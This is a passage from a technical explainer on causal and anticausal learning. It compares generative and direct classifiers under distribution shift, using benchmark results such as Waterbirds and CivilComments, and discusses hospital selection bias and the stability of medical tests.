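In an anticausal task, the covariance is positive unless f is a straight line, so a small enough correction reduces the error. But in a causal task the covariance is zero, so any correction increases the error. Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge that real relations are rarely free of noise and that their definition of independence is "rather simplistic".

### Features that include both causes and effects

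Doctors predict a disease from its causes (risk factors) as well as its effects (symptoms). In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) argue that when both are used, the useful information in unlabelled data lies in the distribution of the effects given the causes. They replace the cluster assumption with a conditional one, under which patients share a label if their symptoms depend on their risk factors in the same way.

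Suppose a blood marker rises by 1 unit per decade of age, and a disease adds 2 units at any age. The unlabelled patients come from a children's ward and a geriatric ward. An ordinary clustering method would separate the children from the elderly. Patients of the same age, however, would form two groups 2 units apart.

One method von Kügelgen and colleagues propose, conditional self-learning, fits a separate function from causes to effects for each label. It then finds the unlabelled patient who best fits any of these functions, gives that patient the function's label, refits the function, and repeats. They tested it on three artificial datasets and two medical ones, with 10 or 20 labelled examples and 200 unlabelled ones. It was the only semi-supervised method that beat ordinary logistic regression on all five.

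On the heart disease data, conditional self-learning raised accuracy from 52.6% to 71.9%, but a support vector machine that places its boundary where data points are sparse reached 74.6% without causal information. The generative methods, which modelled the effects as normally distributed, reached 51.8%, slightly worse than logistic regression. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to a wrong model of the distribution, which is a risk for anyone who uses unlabelled data to fit P(X|Y).

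*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for more complex causal relations between features and labels.

### How fast the error falls

In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) calculated how much labelled and unlabelled data contribute in each direction. They assume m labelled examples from an old population and n unlabelled ones from a new population, where the model will make its predictions. The table shows how the excess risk (the model's average loss minus that of the best possible predictor) shrinks with more data. Here k is the number of values the features can take, K is the number of labels, and each distribution has a single unknown parameter.

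| What differs between the populations | Causal task | Anticausal task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | k/m | (K + 1)/(m + n) |
| Distribution of the cause | k/m | 1/n + K/(m + n) |
| Mechanism | Does not shrink to zero | K/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Both | Does not shrink to zero | (K + 1)/n |

Each fraction is a number of parameters divided by the number of examples that provide information about them. Under label shift, for example, only the n new examples provide information about the new P(Y), but both sets help to estimate the K distributions in P(X|Y). In a causal task, n does not appear, so the error depends only on the labelled data. These rates leave out constant factors, and in a simulation by Wu and colleagues a labelled example was more useful than an unlabelled one.

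When everything has changed, as in the last row, unlabelled data alone can be enough for an anticausal task only if we know the form of each P(X|Y) in advance and can recover the separate distributions from their mixture. This recovery is impossible in the fever example. Even when it is possible, we cannot tell from unlabelled data which label belongs to which distribution. Wu and colleagues note that their result holds only up to swapping the labels, unless a further constraint identifies them.

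### When unlabelled inputs help in a causal task

*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (Geiger and Kern, 2025) confirms that unlabelled causes cannot improve a Bayesian estimate of the mechanism if initial beliefs about the causes' distribution and the mechanism are independent. If those beliefs link the two, more unlabelled causes do change the estimate, but only because of that assumption. In simulations where the assumed link did not exist, adding unlabelled causes slowed learning of the mechanism.

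Unlabelled inputs can still improve a model's average performance. For example, a straight line cannot fit braking distances at every speed, so an engineer who uses one should make it most accurate at the speeds people usually drive. Recordings of speeds alone show which speeds those are, even though they contain no information about braking. Knowing P(X) does not improve the best prediction for any particular x, but it shows where errors most affect the average loss. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this distinction to explain why some semi-supervised methods provably reduce the average loss whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

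A hidden common cause can also make unlabelled inputs informative. If shipyard workers smoke more than other people and also breathe in asbestos, a histogram of smoking might have two humps, one for each group. The risk of lung cancer would then rise sharply between the humps because of the asbestos, not the smoking.

Representation learning is probably the exception that matters most in practice. Many models first turn a text or an image into numerical features and then predict the label from those. Geiger and Kern point out that unlabelled inputs can help a model learn better features, and so bring it closer to the correct P(Y|X), even if the inputs carry no information about the mechanism. Pretraining a language model on unlabelled text can therefore help with causal tasks such as parsing and summarisation.

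## Deep generative classifiers under distribution shift

A generative classifier needs an accurate model of P(X|Y). For a long time nobody had one for photographs, because naive Bayes and normal distributions are far too crude to describe pixels. Image generators and language models can now model P(X|Y) much more accurately, and several research groups have used them as classifiers. In some experiments, these classifiers made far fewer errors than direct predictors when the test data differed from the training data. The 2012 argument cannot explain those results, because it applies only when P(X|Y) stays the same, and in these experiments P(X|Y) changed too.

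### Early attempts

In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf proposed solving anticausal tasks by search. If a program can compute the effect of any cause, a computer can try one cause after another until it finds one that produces the observed effect. To recognise a cat in a photograph, for example, it could use a graphics engine to render a library of objects from all angles until an image matched the photograph. If the causal model is known and deterministic and there are finitely many causes, the search always finds a valid cause when one exists. A direct predictor would still be useful for choosing which causes to try first.

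They preferred search because an inverse can be much harder to compute than the mechanism. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. They concede that many inverses are easy, especially when the goal is only to predict a label, such as which digit someone wrote, rather than the brain activity behind it. The proposal also assumes the hardest part, an exact causal model, which nobody has for photographs. And if several causes can produce the same image, the first match found may be the wrong one.

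Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already tried a learned version of this idea, called analysis by synthesis, in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They trained a separate generative model for each handwritten digit. To classify an image, they searched each model for the style that best reproduced the image, then compared the results. The classifier resisted many adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error.

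In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) found that their generative classifiers were robust on handwritten digits but not on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial images. In line with Vapnik's objection, they traced part of the problem to maximum-likelihood training, which rewards a model for describing every detail of an image, even though the label accounts for very little of that detail.

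### Classifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which power many image generators, learn to remove noise from images. During training, a computer mixes an image x with random normal noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

ᾱ_t is close to 1 at low noise levels, where the image is nearly clean, and close to 0 at high ones. The network takes the noisy image x_t, the noise level t and the label y, and outputs ε_θ(x_t, t, y), an estimate of the added noise.

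To classify a new image, we add noise to it ourselves and measure how well the network estimates that noise under each label:

error(y) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² over noise levels and noise samples

The prediction is the label with the lowest error. If the photograph shows a duck, a network should separate the bird from the noise slightly better when given the label "waterbird" than when given "landbird".

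The error stands in for P(X|Y), which a diffusion model cannot compute directly. *DiffImaginE* (2026) notes that, with suitable weights on the noise levels, the negative error equals a lower bound on log P(x|y), apart from a constant that is the same for every label. However, *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) points out that equal weights give more accurate predictions than the weights that give the bound. The more accurate score is therefore not a log-likelihood, and we cannot simply add log P(y) to it. To adapt such a classifier to a new label distribution, we must calibrate it first, as we would a direct predictor.

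The procedure is also slow. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, averaged over 100 noise samples for each label, so a task with two labels took 200 passes through the network per image, while a direct predictor needs one. They used the same samples for both labels, which prevents a lucky sample from favouring one of them. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) describes a classifier that uses 250 evaluations per label on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. That amounts to 250,000 evaluations per image if it tries every label equally often.

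### Classifying with a language model

A language model can calculate the probability of a text exactly. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of autoregressive model, with the label before the text, as Kasa and colleagues did in their 2025 comparison of training-set sizes. The log-likelihood of a text with words x₁ to xₙ is then a sum over its words:

log P(x|y) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

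This takes one pass through the network for each label.

Suppose a comment has three words. After the label "toxic", a language model assigns them probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.0001. After "not toxic", it assigns them 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.00003. The comment is 3.3 times as probable under "toxic". But if only one comment in nine is toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 8, and the probability that this one is toxic is 29%. A classifier would therefore call it toxic only if it left out P(Y).

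An existing language model can serve as a generative classifier without changing its weights, if the prompt contains the label and the model scores the text that follows. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2022) called this a noisy channel approach in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. With only a few labelled examples, it was more accurate on average than predicting the label from the text, and its results varied less between runs. They recommended it for small or unbalanced training sets and for labels that do not occur in training.

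### Five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with direct predictors on five standard tests of distribution shift. Three of them contain a spurious feature, which goes with the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere:

- Waterbirds asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land.
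- CelebA asks whether a person in a photograph is blond. Few of the blond people are men.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. Mentions of certain demographic groups are correlated with toxicity.

Li and colleagues report worst-group accuracy for these, for example on waterbirds in front of land. In Camelyon, the task is to predict whether a tissue image contains a tumour, and the test images come from a hospital not seen in training. In FMoW, the task is to identify what a satellite image shows, such as an airport, and the model is tested on later years and on the region where it does worst.

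The direct predictors were ResNets for images and a transformer encoder for the comments. Besides standard training, Li and colleagues tried three methods designed to handle spurious features. Two use the errors of a first network to choose which examples to emphasize when training a second, and the third samples every class equally often. Each pair of numbers below gives the percent accuracy on ordinary test data, then under the shift.

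| Dataset | Standard training | Best other direct method under the shift | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 / 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best under all five shifts, but by widely varying margins. On CelebA, sampling the classes equally did almost as well and required no extra computation when the model was used. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier was also much better on ordinary test data. When Li and colleagues plotted accuracy under the shift against ordinary accuracy for many training runs, both kinds of model lay on the same line for these two datasets, so the generative classifier's advantage under the shift was in line with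 its higher ordinary accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, it did better under the shift than a direct predictor with the same ordinary accuracy, which researchers call effective robustness.

On CivilComments, the generative classifier is less accurate overall than a classifier that never predicts toxicity, which would be right 89% of the time because only about 11% of the comments are toxic. One possible reason is that the generative classifier ignores the prior. Li and colleagues' general algorithm multiplies P(X|Y) by P(Y), but their description of the text classifier leaves P(Y) out. As in the three-word example, ignoring the prior makes a classifier call more comments toxic. This lowers its overall accuracy but raises its accuracy on toxic comments, including those in the groups where a direct predictor often misses them. Some of the gain from 53.3% to 61.4%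 may therefore come from a different decision threshold rather than better features.

### Why a stable mechanism cannot explain the gains

The 2012 argument favours modelling P(X|Y) because P(X|Y) stays the same when P(Y) changes. In these benchmarks it does not stay the same. With g for the group, such as the background in Waterbirds, the mechanism is a mixture:

P(X|Y) = Σ P(g|Y) P(X|Y, g), summing over all groups g

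Waterbirds in front of land may look the same everywhere, but how common such images are varies between datasets. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on only one such group, as if it made up all of the test data. On Camelyon, the new hospital stains and photographs its tissue differently, so P(X|Y, g) changes too.

A perfect model of the training P(X|Y) would not solve the problem. Suppose that 95% of waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water, 95% of landbirds appear in front of land, and the two are equally common. A land background then favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If the shape of a bird in front of land favours "waterbird" by 10 to 1, the posterior odds of a waterbird are 10 to 19, and the classifier predicts a landbird. A perfect direct predictor would give the same odds, since both follow from the same joint distribution.

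Any difference between the two must therefore come from what they fail to learn. CivilComments gives another reason to doubt the causal explanation. Annotators rated the comments' toxicity after reading them, so by Jin and colleagues' criterion the text causes the label, and the direct predictor, rather than the generative classifier, models the causal mechanism.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on causation. A direct predictor can classify most training photographs by their backgrounds. Once it does so confidently, these photographs hardly affect its training, and it can memorise the few exceptions. A generative classifier has to model the whole photograph, so it must eventually learn what the birds look like as well as the backgrounds.

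### Testing the explanation

Li and colleagues first used the size of each comment's gradient to measure how strongly it influenced training over time on CivilComments. For the direct predictor, the influence of comments that fit the spurious pattern soon vanished, while the influence of the exceptions started high and then decayed. For the generative classifier, both kinds of comment had a similar influence throughout training, and that influence grew slightly.

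This is what the explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence that the model keeps learning useful features. As Li and colleagues note, a generative model's gradient for a single example never reaches zero, because the model can always make that example more probable. Much of the continued learning may concern words unrelated to toxicity.

A second test asked whether modelling the text helps in itself, as it does in pretraining. They trained the same language model in three ways:

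| What the model learns | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y\|X) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| P(X) and P(Y\|X), with the label after the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| P(X\|Y), with the label before the text | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning P(X) as well made no real difference. The three models have the same architecture and size, so this is the best-controlled comparison in the study, though a difference in thresholds may affect it too.

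The image comparison is less even, because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet only 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger ResNets, but these did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW extra size helped only up to a point. Even the largest ResNet was several times smaller than the diffusion model, and the architectures also differed. A larger diffusion model was not always better either. On Camelyon, one with less than a fifth of the parameters did considerably better at the new hospital.

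The diffusion models also had some help from outside data, because the network that compresses their input images had already been trained on other photographs. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy under the shift rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds. The gain over standard training on Waterbirds was still 29.5 points, down from 47.2.

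### A Gaussian model of spurious features

To find out when a generative classifier should do better, Li and colleagues studied a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1, both equally often, and there are three kinds of features:

- The core feature is normally distributed around y with a standard deviation of σ.
- The spurious feature equals yB with probability 0.9 and −yB with probability 0.1, where B sets its size.
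- The noise features, of which there are about a thousand, are normally distributed around zero whatever the label.

They set σ = 0.15, so that the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly, and gave the noise features a variance of 0.36. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis and the direct one was logistic regression. Both reached similar ordinary accuracy, but discriminant analysis did much better on examples where the spurious feature has the wrong sign. It gave that feature almost no weight even with 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it.

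The weights show why. Discriminant analysis weights each feature by the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class, at least when the features are independent given the label. With unlimited data and B = 1, this gives:

- core feature: 2 / 0.15² = 88.9
- spurious feature: 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4

The spurious feature has a within-class variance of 0.36 because it is wrong 10% of the time, while the core feature hardly varies within a class. So when the spurious feature is wrong, it cannot outweigh the core feature.

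Logistic regression behaves differently because there are more features than examples. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and ordinary training leads to the smallest. The noise features of each example form a nearly unique pattern with a squared length of about 1,000 × 0.36 = 360, compared with 1 for the core feature, so tiny weights on this pattern are enough to memorise an exception. The model can therefore keep its weights small by using the spurious feature for most examples and memorising the rest. For 32 examples with three exceptions and B = 1, a rough calculation gives the spurious feature about 80% as much weight as the core feature.

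When Li and colleagues raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, the result reversed, and discriminant analysis did consistently worse than logistic regression on both ordinary data and the exceptions. The core feature's weight falls to 2 / 0.6² = 5.6, not much above the spurious feature's 4.4. With unlimited data, discriminant analysis would classify only 63% of the exceptions correctly, compared with 84% for logistic regression.

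This gap arises because discriminant analysis has the wrong model of P(X|Y): it treats the spurious feature as normally distributed, although the feature takes only two values. When that feature points to a label, discriminant analysis gives a likelihood ratio of 85 to 1 instead of the true 9 to 1. The error is harmless at σ = 0.15, where the core feature is much stronger, but it determines many predictions at σ = 0.6, and more data would not correct it.

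Li and colleagues also varied B and the variance of the noise features, using 32 training examples. When the noise was strong, logistic regression overfitted, and discriminant analysis did better on both ordinary and shifted data. When the noise was weak, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and discriminant analysis did better on shifted data. They assign Waterbirds and FMoW to the strong-noise case and CelebA and CivilComments to the intermediate one, but they infer this from the classifiers' results. Nobody can yet measure the strength of the noise in a set of photographs and use it to predict which classifier will do better.

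### Other networks and stronger baselines

In 2026, Sudakov and colleagues repeated three of the image tests with more closely matched models, all transformers of similar size trained from scratch on each dataset. Besides a diffusion model, they used autoregressive models, which cut an image into 256 pieces and predict them one by one, as a language model predicts words. Earlier models of this type predict the pieces in a fixed order, usually row by row. Sudakov and colleagues instead averaged the log-likelihood over 20 random orders, because the log-likelihood from a single order tends to depend on only a few parts of the image.

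| Larger models, accuracy under the shift | CelebA | FMoW | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct predictor, standard training | 35.9% | 14.0% | 53.8% |
| Direct predictor, classes sampled equally | 45.3% | 13.0% | 54.3% |
| Diffusion | 59.6% | 27.4% | 52.5% |
| Autoregressive, fixed order | 59.4% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| Autoregressive, 20 random orders | 63.9% | 27.3% | 76.3% |

The generative classifiers again beat the direct predictors on CelebA and FMoW. But on Camelyon the diffusion model lost its advantage. Its accuracy was 52.5%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 90.8% for theirs. Modelling P(X|Y) was evidently not enough by itself, since the result depended heavily on the network and on the order in which it processed the image.

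The direct predictors in this comparison were also weak. Transformers usually need more training images than ResNets. On each of the three datasets, at least one ResNet trained by Li and colleagues beat every model in the table, with 68.9% on CelebA, 31.8% on FMoW and 78.3% on Camelyon. The two studies differ in other ways, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, changing the direct predictor's architecture apparently matters about as much as replacing it with a generative classifier.

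On ImageNet, Sudakov and colleagues compared their models with a stronger baseline, DINOv2, which learns image features without labels for a simple classifier to use. Their largest autoregressive model was slightly less accurate than DINOv2 on ordinary photographs (81.3% against 82.7%). It was more accurate on sketches (45.9% against 35.4%) and on artistic renditions such as paintings (53.0% against 48.6%), but less accurate on photographs chosen because other classifiers get them wrong (23.3% against 34.5%). It was also up to 25 times as fast as a diffusion classifier, though it still needed 20 passes for each of the 1,000 labels. All these models, including DINOv2, learned from ImageNet alone, whereas Meta trained the public version of DINOv2 on far more images.

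### Pretrained image models

In practice, most people start from a pretrained model. Li and colleagues tested one on CelebA, a ResNet pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Pretraining improved the ResNet, but it still did worse under the shift than a generative classifier with similar ordinary accuracy. They did not run this comparison on Waterbirds, where the generative classifier's advantage was largest.

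A comparison of two much larger pretrained models favoured the direct predictor. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, turned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 into a classifier and compared it with OpenCLIP, which matches images directly to captions. Both use the same component to read text, so differences in how they process the labels cannot explain the results. In one test, Fathi and colleagues used images in which the object was the same but the background varied:

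| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the background conflicted with the object, and OpenCLIP lost 5 to 7. Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion classifier's scoring rule, which adds up denoising errors over the whole image, so a large background can affect the score more than the object does. For the same reason, the classifier often missed a mismatch between the caption and a small object when a larger object was present.

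This seems to contradict the result on Waterbirds, which also tests whether a classifier ignores the background. But there Li and colleagues compared a diffusion model with ResNets that had seen only the Waterbirds photographs, and the ResNets may have made most of their errors because they could learn so little about birds from those photographs. OpenCLIP, by contrast, has learned to recognise objects against a great variety of backgrounds. A generative classifier has to model everything in an image, so it must learn about the object but also take the background into account.

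The diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at matching attributes to objects. When the task was to identify the colour of one of two pieces of fruit in an image, OpenCLIP gave the other fruit's colour 87% of the time and the diffusion classifier did so 64% of the time. Diffusion classifiers tend to do better on concepts that were common in pretraining, according to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), so their accuracy on rare classes may be lower than their average.

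### Contrary results for text

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, had already found that generative models alone do not prevent a classifier from relying on spurious features. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the same conclusion for text. They also objected to the Gaussian comparison, because discriminant analysis calculates its weights from a formula suited to normally distributed features, whereas logistic regression estimates them iteratively. The difference between the two methods may therefore come from how they estimate the weights rather than from what they model.

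To avoid this, Kasa and colleagues trained two small neural networks of nearly equal size, one direct and one generative, on similar core, spurious and noise features. The direct network performed better overall and on the worst group, and the difference remained with more data.

However, their generative network describes each feature with a single normal distribution, given the label and the preceding features. The spurious feature has two clusters within each class, one for the typical cases and one for the exceptions, so the network overstates the evidence from that feature, as discriminant analysis does. The network's accuracy also fell almost to chance as the number of noise features grew, although a correct model of P(X|Y) would learn that these features have the same distribution in both classes. The experiment shows that a poor model of P(X|Y) can rely heavily on a spurious feature,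 but it does not show how a good one would behave.

Kasa and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite sentences from film reviews in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random. Worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero for the generative classifier, which was built on the language model GPT-2, and to about 27% for BERT, which predicted the label directly.

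Style may be an especially difficult spurious feature for a generative classifier because it affects almost every word. A perfect language model would infer the style from the first few words and count it as evidence only once, at 9 to 1. An imperfect one may count each further "thou" and "doth" as new evidence of a negative review, as naive Bayes would. A direct predictor can make this mistake too, but training penalises wrong labels and would tend to correct it.

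On CivilComments, the results of Kasa and colleagues are nearly the reverse of those reported by Li and colleagues. These are the figures for their largest models trained from scratch:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-2, label before the text | 90.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 92.1% | 54.0% |

Putting the label first, and so modelling P(X|Y), gave the lowest worst-group accuracy here and the highest in the earlier study. Even with pretraining, label-first GPT-2 still reached only 32.8%, compared with 44.8% for pretrained BERT. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero, but its other scores match those of a classifier that labels every comment harmless. It had not learned the task, so its score is not evidence about spurious features.

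The two label-first classifiers also differ in ordinary accuracy, 90.0% against 79.8%. The less accurate one probably labels many more comments as toxic, which would raise its accuracy in groups of toxic comments. Neither study reports a comparison of worst-group accuracy in which the generative and direct classifiers have the same prior or label the same share of comments as toxic, so the results don't separate the effect of modelling P(X|Y) from that of the threshold.

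## When P(X|Y) changes too

The 2012 advice assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same, but it changed in the benchmarks with spurious features. P(X|Y) can change even when the label causes the features as before, for example because people are selected into the dataset differently. We then have to find something else that has stayed fixed to correct the predictions.

### Selection on the features

Suppose that 10% of the people in a town have a disease. Of these, 80% have a fever, and so do 20% of the others. The local hospital admits everyone with a fever and a quarter of those without. These are the numbers per 1,000 people in the town:

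| | Town, fever | Town, no fever | Hospital, fever | Hospital, no fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 80 | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| No disease | 180 | 720 | 180 | 180 |

In both places, 80 of the 260 feverish people have the disease, so P(disease | fever) is 31%. But the fever rates are different in the hospital, where 94% of the people with the disease and 50% of the others have a fever. The disease causes fever in the hospital's patients just as it does in everyone else, but P(X|Y) has changed because fever affects who is admitted.

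The 2012 recipe gives the wrong answer here. Combining the town's fever rates with the hospital's prevalence of 19% gives a feverish patient a 49% probability of disease. The hospital's prevalence is high only because it admits feverish people, so this calculation counts the fever twice. Reweighting a direct predictor by the new prevalence gives the same 49%. Estimating the prevalence from unlabelled patients would be even worse, because a fever rate of 58% in the hospital would imply a prevalence of 64% and a probability of 88%. A direct predictor trained in the town would have been right without correction.

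The statistician Dawid argued in 1976 that, under reasonable conditions, we can estimate the probability of a disease from symptoms without correcting for how hospital admission selects patients by those symptoms. He wanted statisticians to study P(disease | symptoms), and considered the usual focus on P(symptoms | disease) largely inappropriate. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues advised nearly the opposite. Both can be right, because Dawid's advice suits selection by X, and theirs suits changes such as an epidemic, which alters P(Y) directly.

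An epidemic and selective admission can also occur together. If the disease becomes twice as common in the town, the town's prior odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A feverish person's odds of disease rise by the same factor, from 80:180 to 1:1, in both the town and the hospital. The correction therefore works if it uses the change in the town's prevalence, not the difference in prevalence between the town and the hospital.

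All of this requires admission to depend on the disease only through features the model uses. If doctors also admit people who look pale, and nobody records pallor, feverish patients in the hospital will differ from feverish people in the town.

### Which rates carry over

Mixing figures from two places can cause large errors. *Combining Knowledge from Different Sources in Causal Probabilistic Models* (Druzdzel and Díez, 2003) gives an example in which 1.6% of a town's population has a disease and most patients come to hospital because of one symptom. A person with the symptom has a 92% probability of having the disease, both in the town and in the hospital. But someone who combines the town's prevalence with symptom rates from hospital records would calculate a probability of only 6%.

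Druzdzel and Díez offer a rule for deciding which rates carry over, based on a causal graph that includes admission to the hospital. If a variable is not a direct or indirect cause of admission, its probabilities given its direct causes are the same in the hospital as in the town. This condition holds for the result of a blood test that doctors do only after admission, but not for fever, which can lead to admission.

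We can therefore treat the two kinds of feature differently. Suppose the blood test has the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the earlier example, and its result is independent of fever given the disease. If a direct predictor gives a feverish patient odds of 80:180 of having the disease, we can multiply those odds by 18, the likelihood ratio of a positive test. The result is odds of 8:1, or a probability of 89%.

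Using only hospital data is not always enough, either. In another example by Druzdzel and Díez, a patient can be admitted for any one of two symptoms. The symptoms are independent given the disease in the general population, so a modeller treats them as independent given the disease in the hospital too. For a patient with both symptoms, this model gives a 17% probability of disease, but the correct figure is 98%.

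The error comes from the healthy patients, because most of those with a symptom came to the hospital for that one symptom and hardly any have both. The model multiplies the two symptom rates and predicts that 8.5% of healthy patients have both symptoms, about 200 times the actual rate. Letting the rate of the second symptom depend on the first corrects this. Naive Bayes would have the same error, even though the label causes both features. Logistic regression could avoid it. Admission depends only on the symptoms, so P(disease | symptoms) is the same in the hospital as in the general population, where the log posterior odds are a constant plus one term for each symptom.

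### Mixed subgroups and the dispute over ROC curves

Researchers argued about whether P(X|Y) is stable before the 2012 paper, in a debate on how to evaluate classifiers. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate at every threshold. Both rates depend only on P(X|Y), so the curve stays the same under label shift, and many researchers recommended it for that reason.

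Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, objected that class proportions rarely change without P(X|Y) changing too. Their main example is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and she has no other commitments, as Fawcett and Flach (2005) summarise it in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*.

Suppose that the weather is pleasant on half of all days and she is free on half, independently, so she plays on 25% of days. A classifier that predicts golf whenever the weather is pleasant has a false-alarm rate of 33%, because the weather is pleasant on a third of the days when she doesn't play. If she retires and is free on 90% of days, she plays on 45% of days, and the false-alarm rate falls to 9%. The classifier's ROC curve changes even though the weather and her rule for playing stay the same.

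Fawcett and Flach accept this example but reply that its features cause its label, whereas in many other tasks the label causes the features. When an infection spreads, more people have it, but they should show the same symptoms in the same proportions unless the organism mutates. Similarly, an ageing heating element in a factory produces more defective fluorescent tubes, but the defects look the same. Fawcett and Flach were using the distinction between causal and anticausal tasks seven years before Schölkopf and colleagues named it.

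Their third example, phone fraud, shows that P(X|Y) can change even when the task is anticausal. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies. If a promotion attracts mostly teenagers, the overall behaviour of legitimate customers changes, even if each subgroup behaves as before. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 10% of business users and 1% of all other legitimate customers. Its false-alarm rate is 2.8% when 20% of legitimate customers are business users, and 6.4% when 60% are.

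If the company knows which subgroup each past customer belonged to, it can treat the subgroups as separate labels. P(X | subgroup) is still fixed, so the change in the mix is ordinary label shift with more labels. The company can train a model to predict the subgroup directly from X, correct the predicted probabilities for the new mix, and then add up the probabilities of the fraudulent subgroups.

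Without such records, data from several old populations can serve the same purpose. In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2015), Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf assume that, for each label, the new P(X|Y) is a weighted combination of the old ones. If 20% of customers were business users in one country and 60% in another, the mix in a new country with 50% is a quarter of the first mix plus three quarters of the second. The weights must sum to one but can be negative, so the mix in a country with 80% business users is 1.5 times the second minus half of the first.

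Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf choose the weights and the new label distribution so that the combination matches the distribution of the new unlabelled features. They prove that this recovers the new P(X|Y) if combinations of the old distributions for different labels are always linearly independent. This condition would fail for the fraud detector if, for instance, fraudsters and legitimate customers each had a subgroup with the same calling pattern. An increase in that pattern could then mean more fraud or more of those legitimate customers, and we could not tell which from unlabelled data.

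### How stable are medical tests?

Fawcett and Flach thought that critics of the assumption that P(X|Y) stays the same should ask how often it fails in practice. The best evidence on this probably comes from medicine, where researchers have measured the sensitivity and specificity of many tests in different populations.

Doctors call the variation between populations the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree. For example, someone has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, but any measurement contains some error. The error rarely changes the result for someone whose true level is 12, but it can easily put someone at 7.1 below the threshold.

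P(measurement | true glucose) can therefore stay fixed while P(measurement | diabetes) changes, because the second depends on how many people with diabetes are close to the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated populations with different average levels of such a trait. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Each varied by about 30% over the simulated range, and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold. The phone-fraud example has the same problem, but with separate subgroups instead of a continuous range of severity.

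The way researchers recruit patients has a similar effect. In a hypothetical example, a doctor considers a test for bacterial infections in a practice where 10% of patients with respiratory symptoms have one. One study, with patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from its orthopaedic clinic, included mostly people who were clearly infected or clearly not. It reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, so a positive result in the doctor's practice would mean a 78% probability of infection. A second study, in the general population, reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make that probability 50%.

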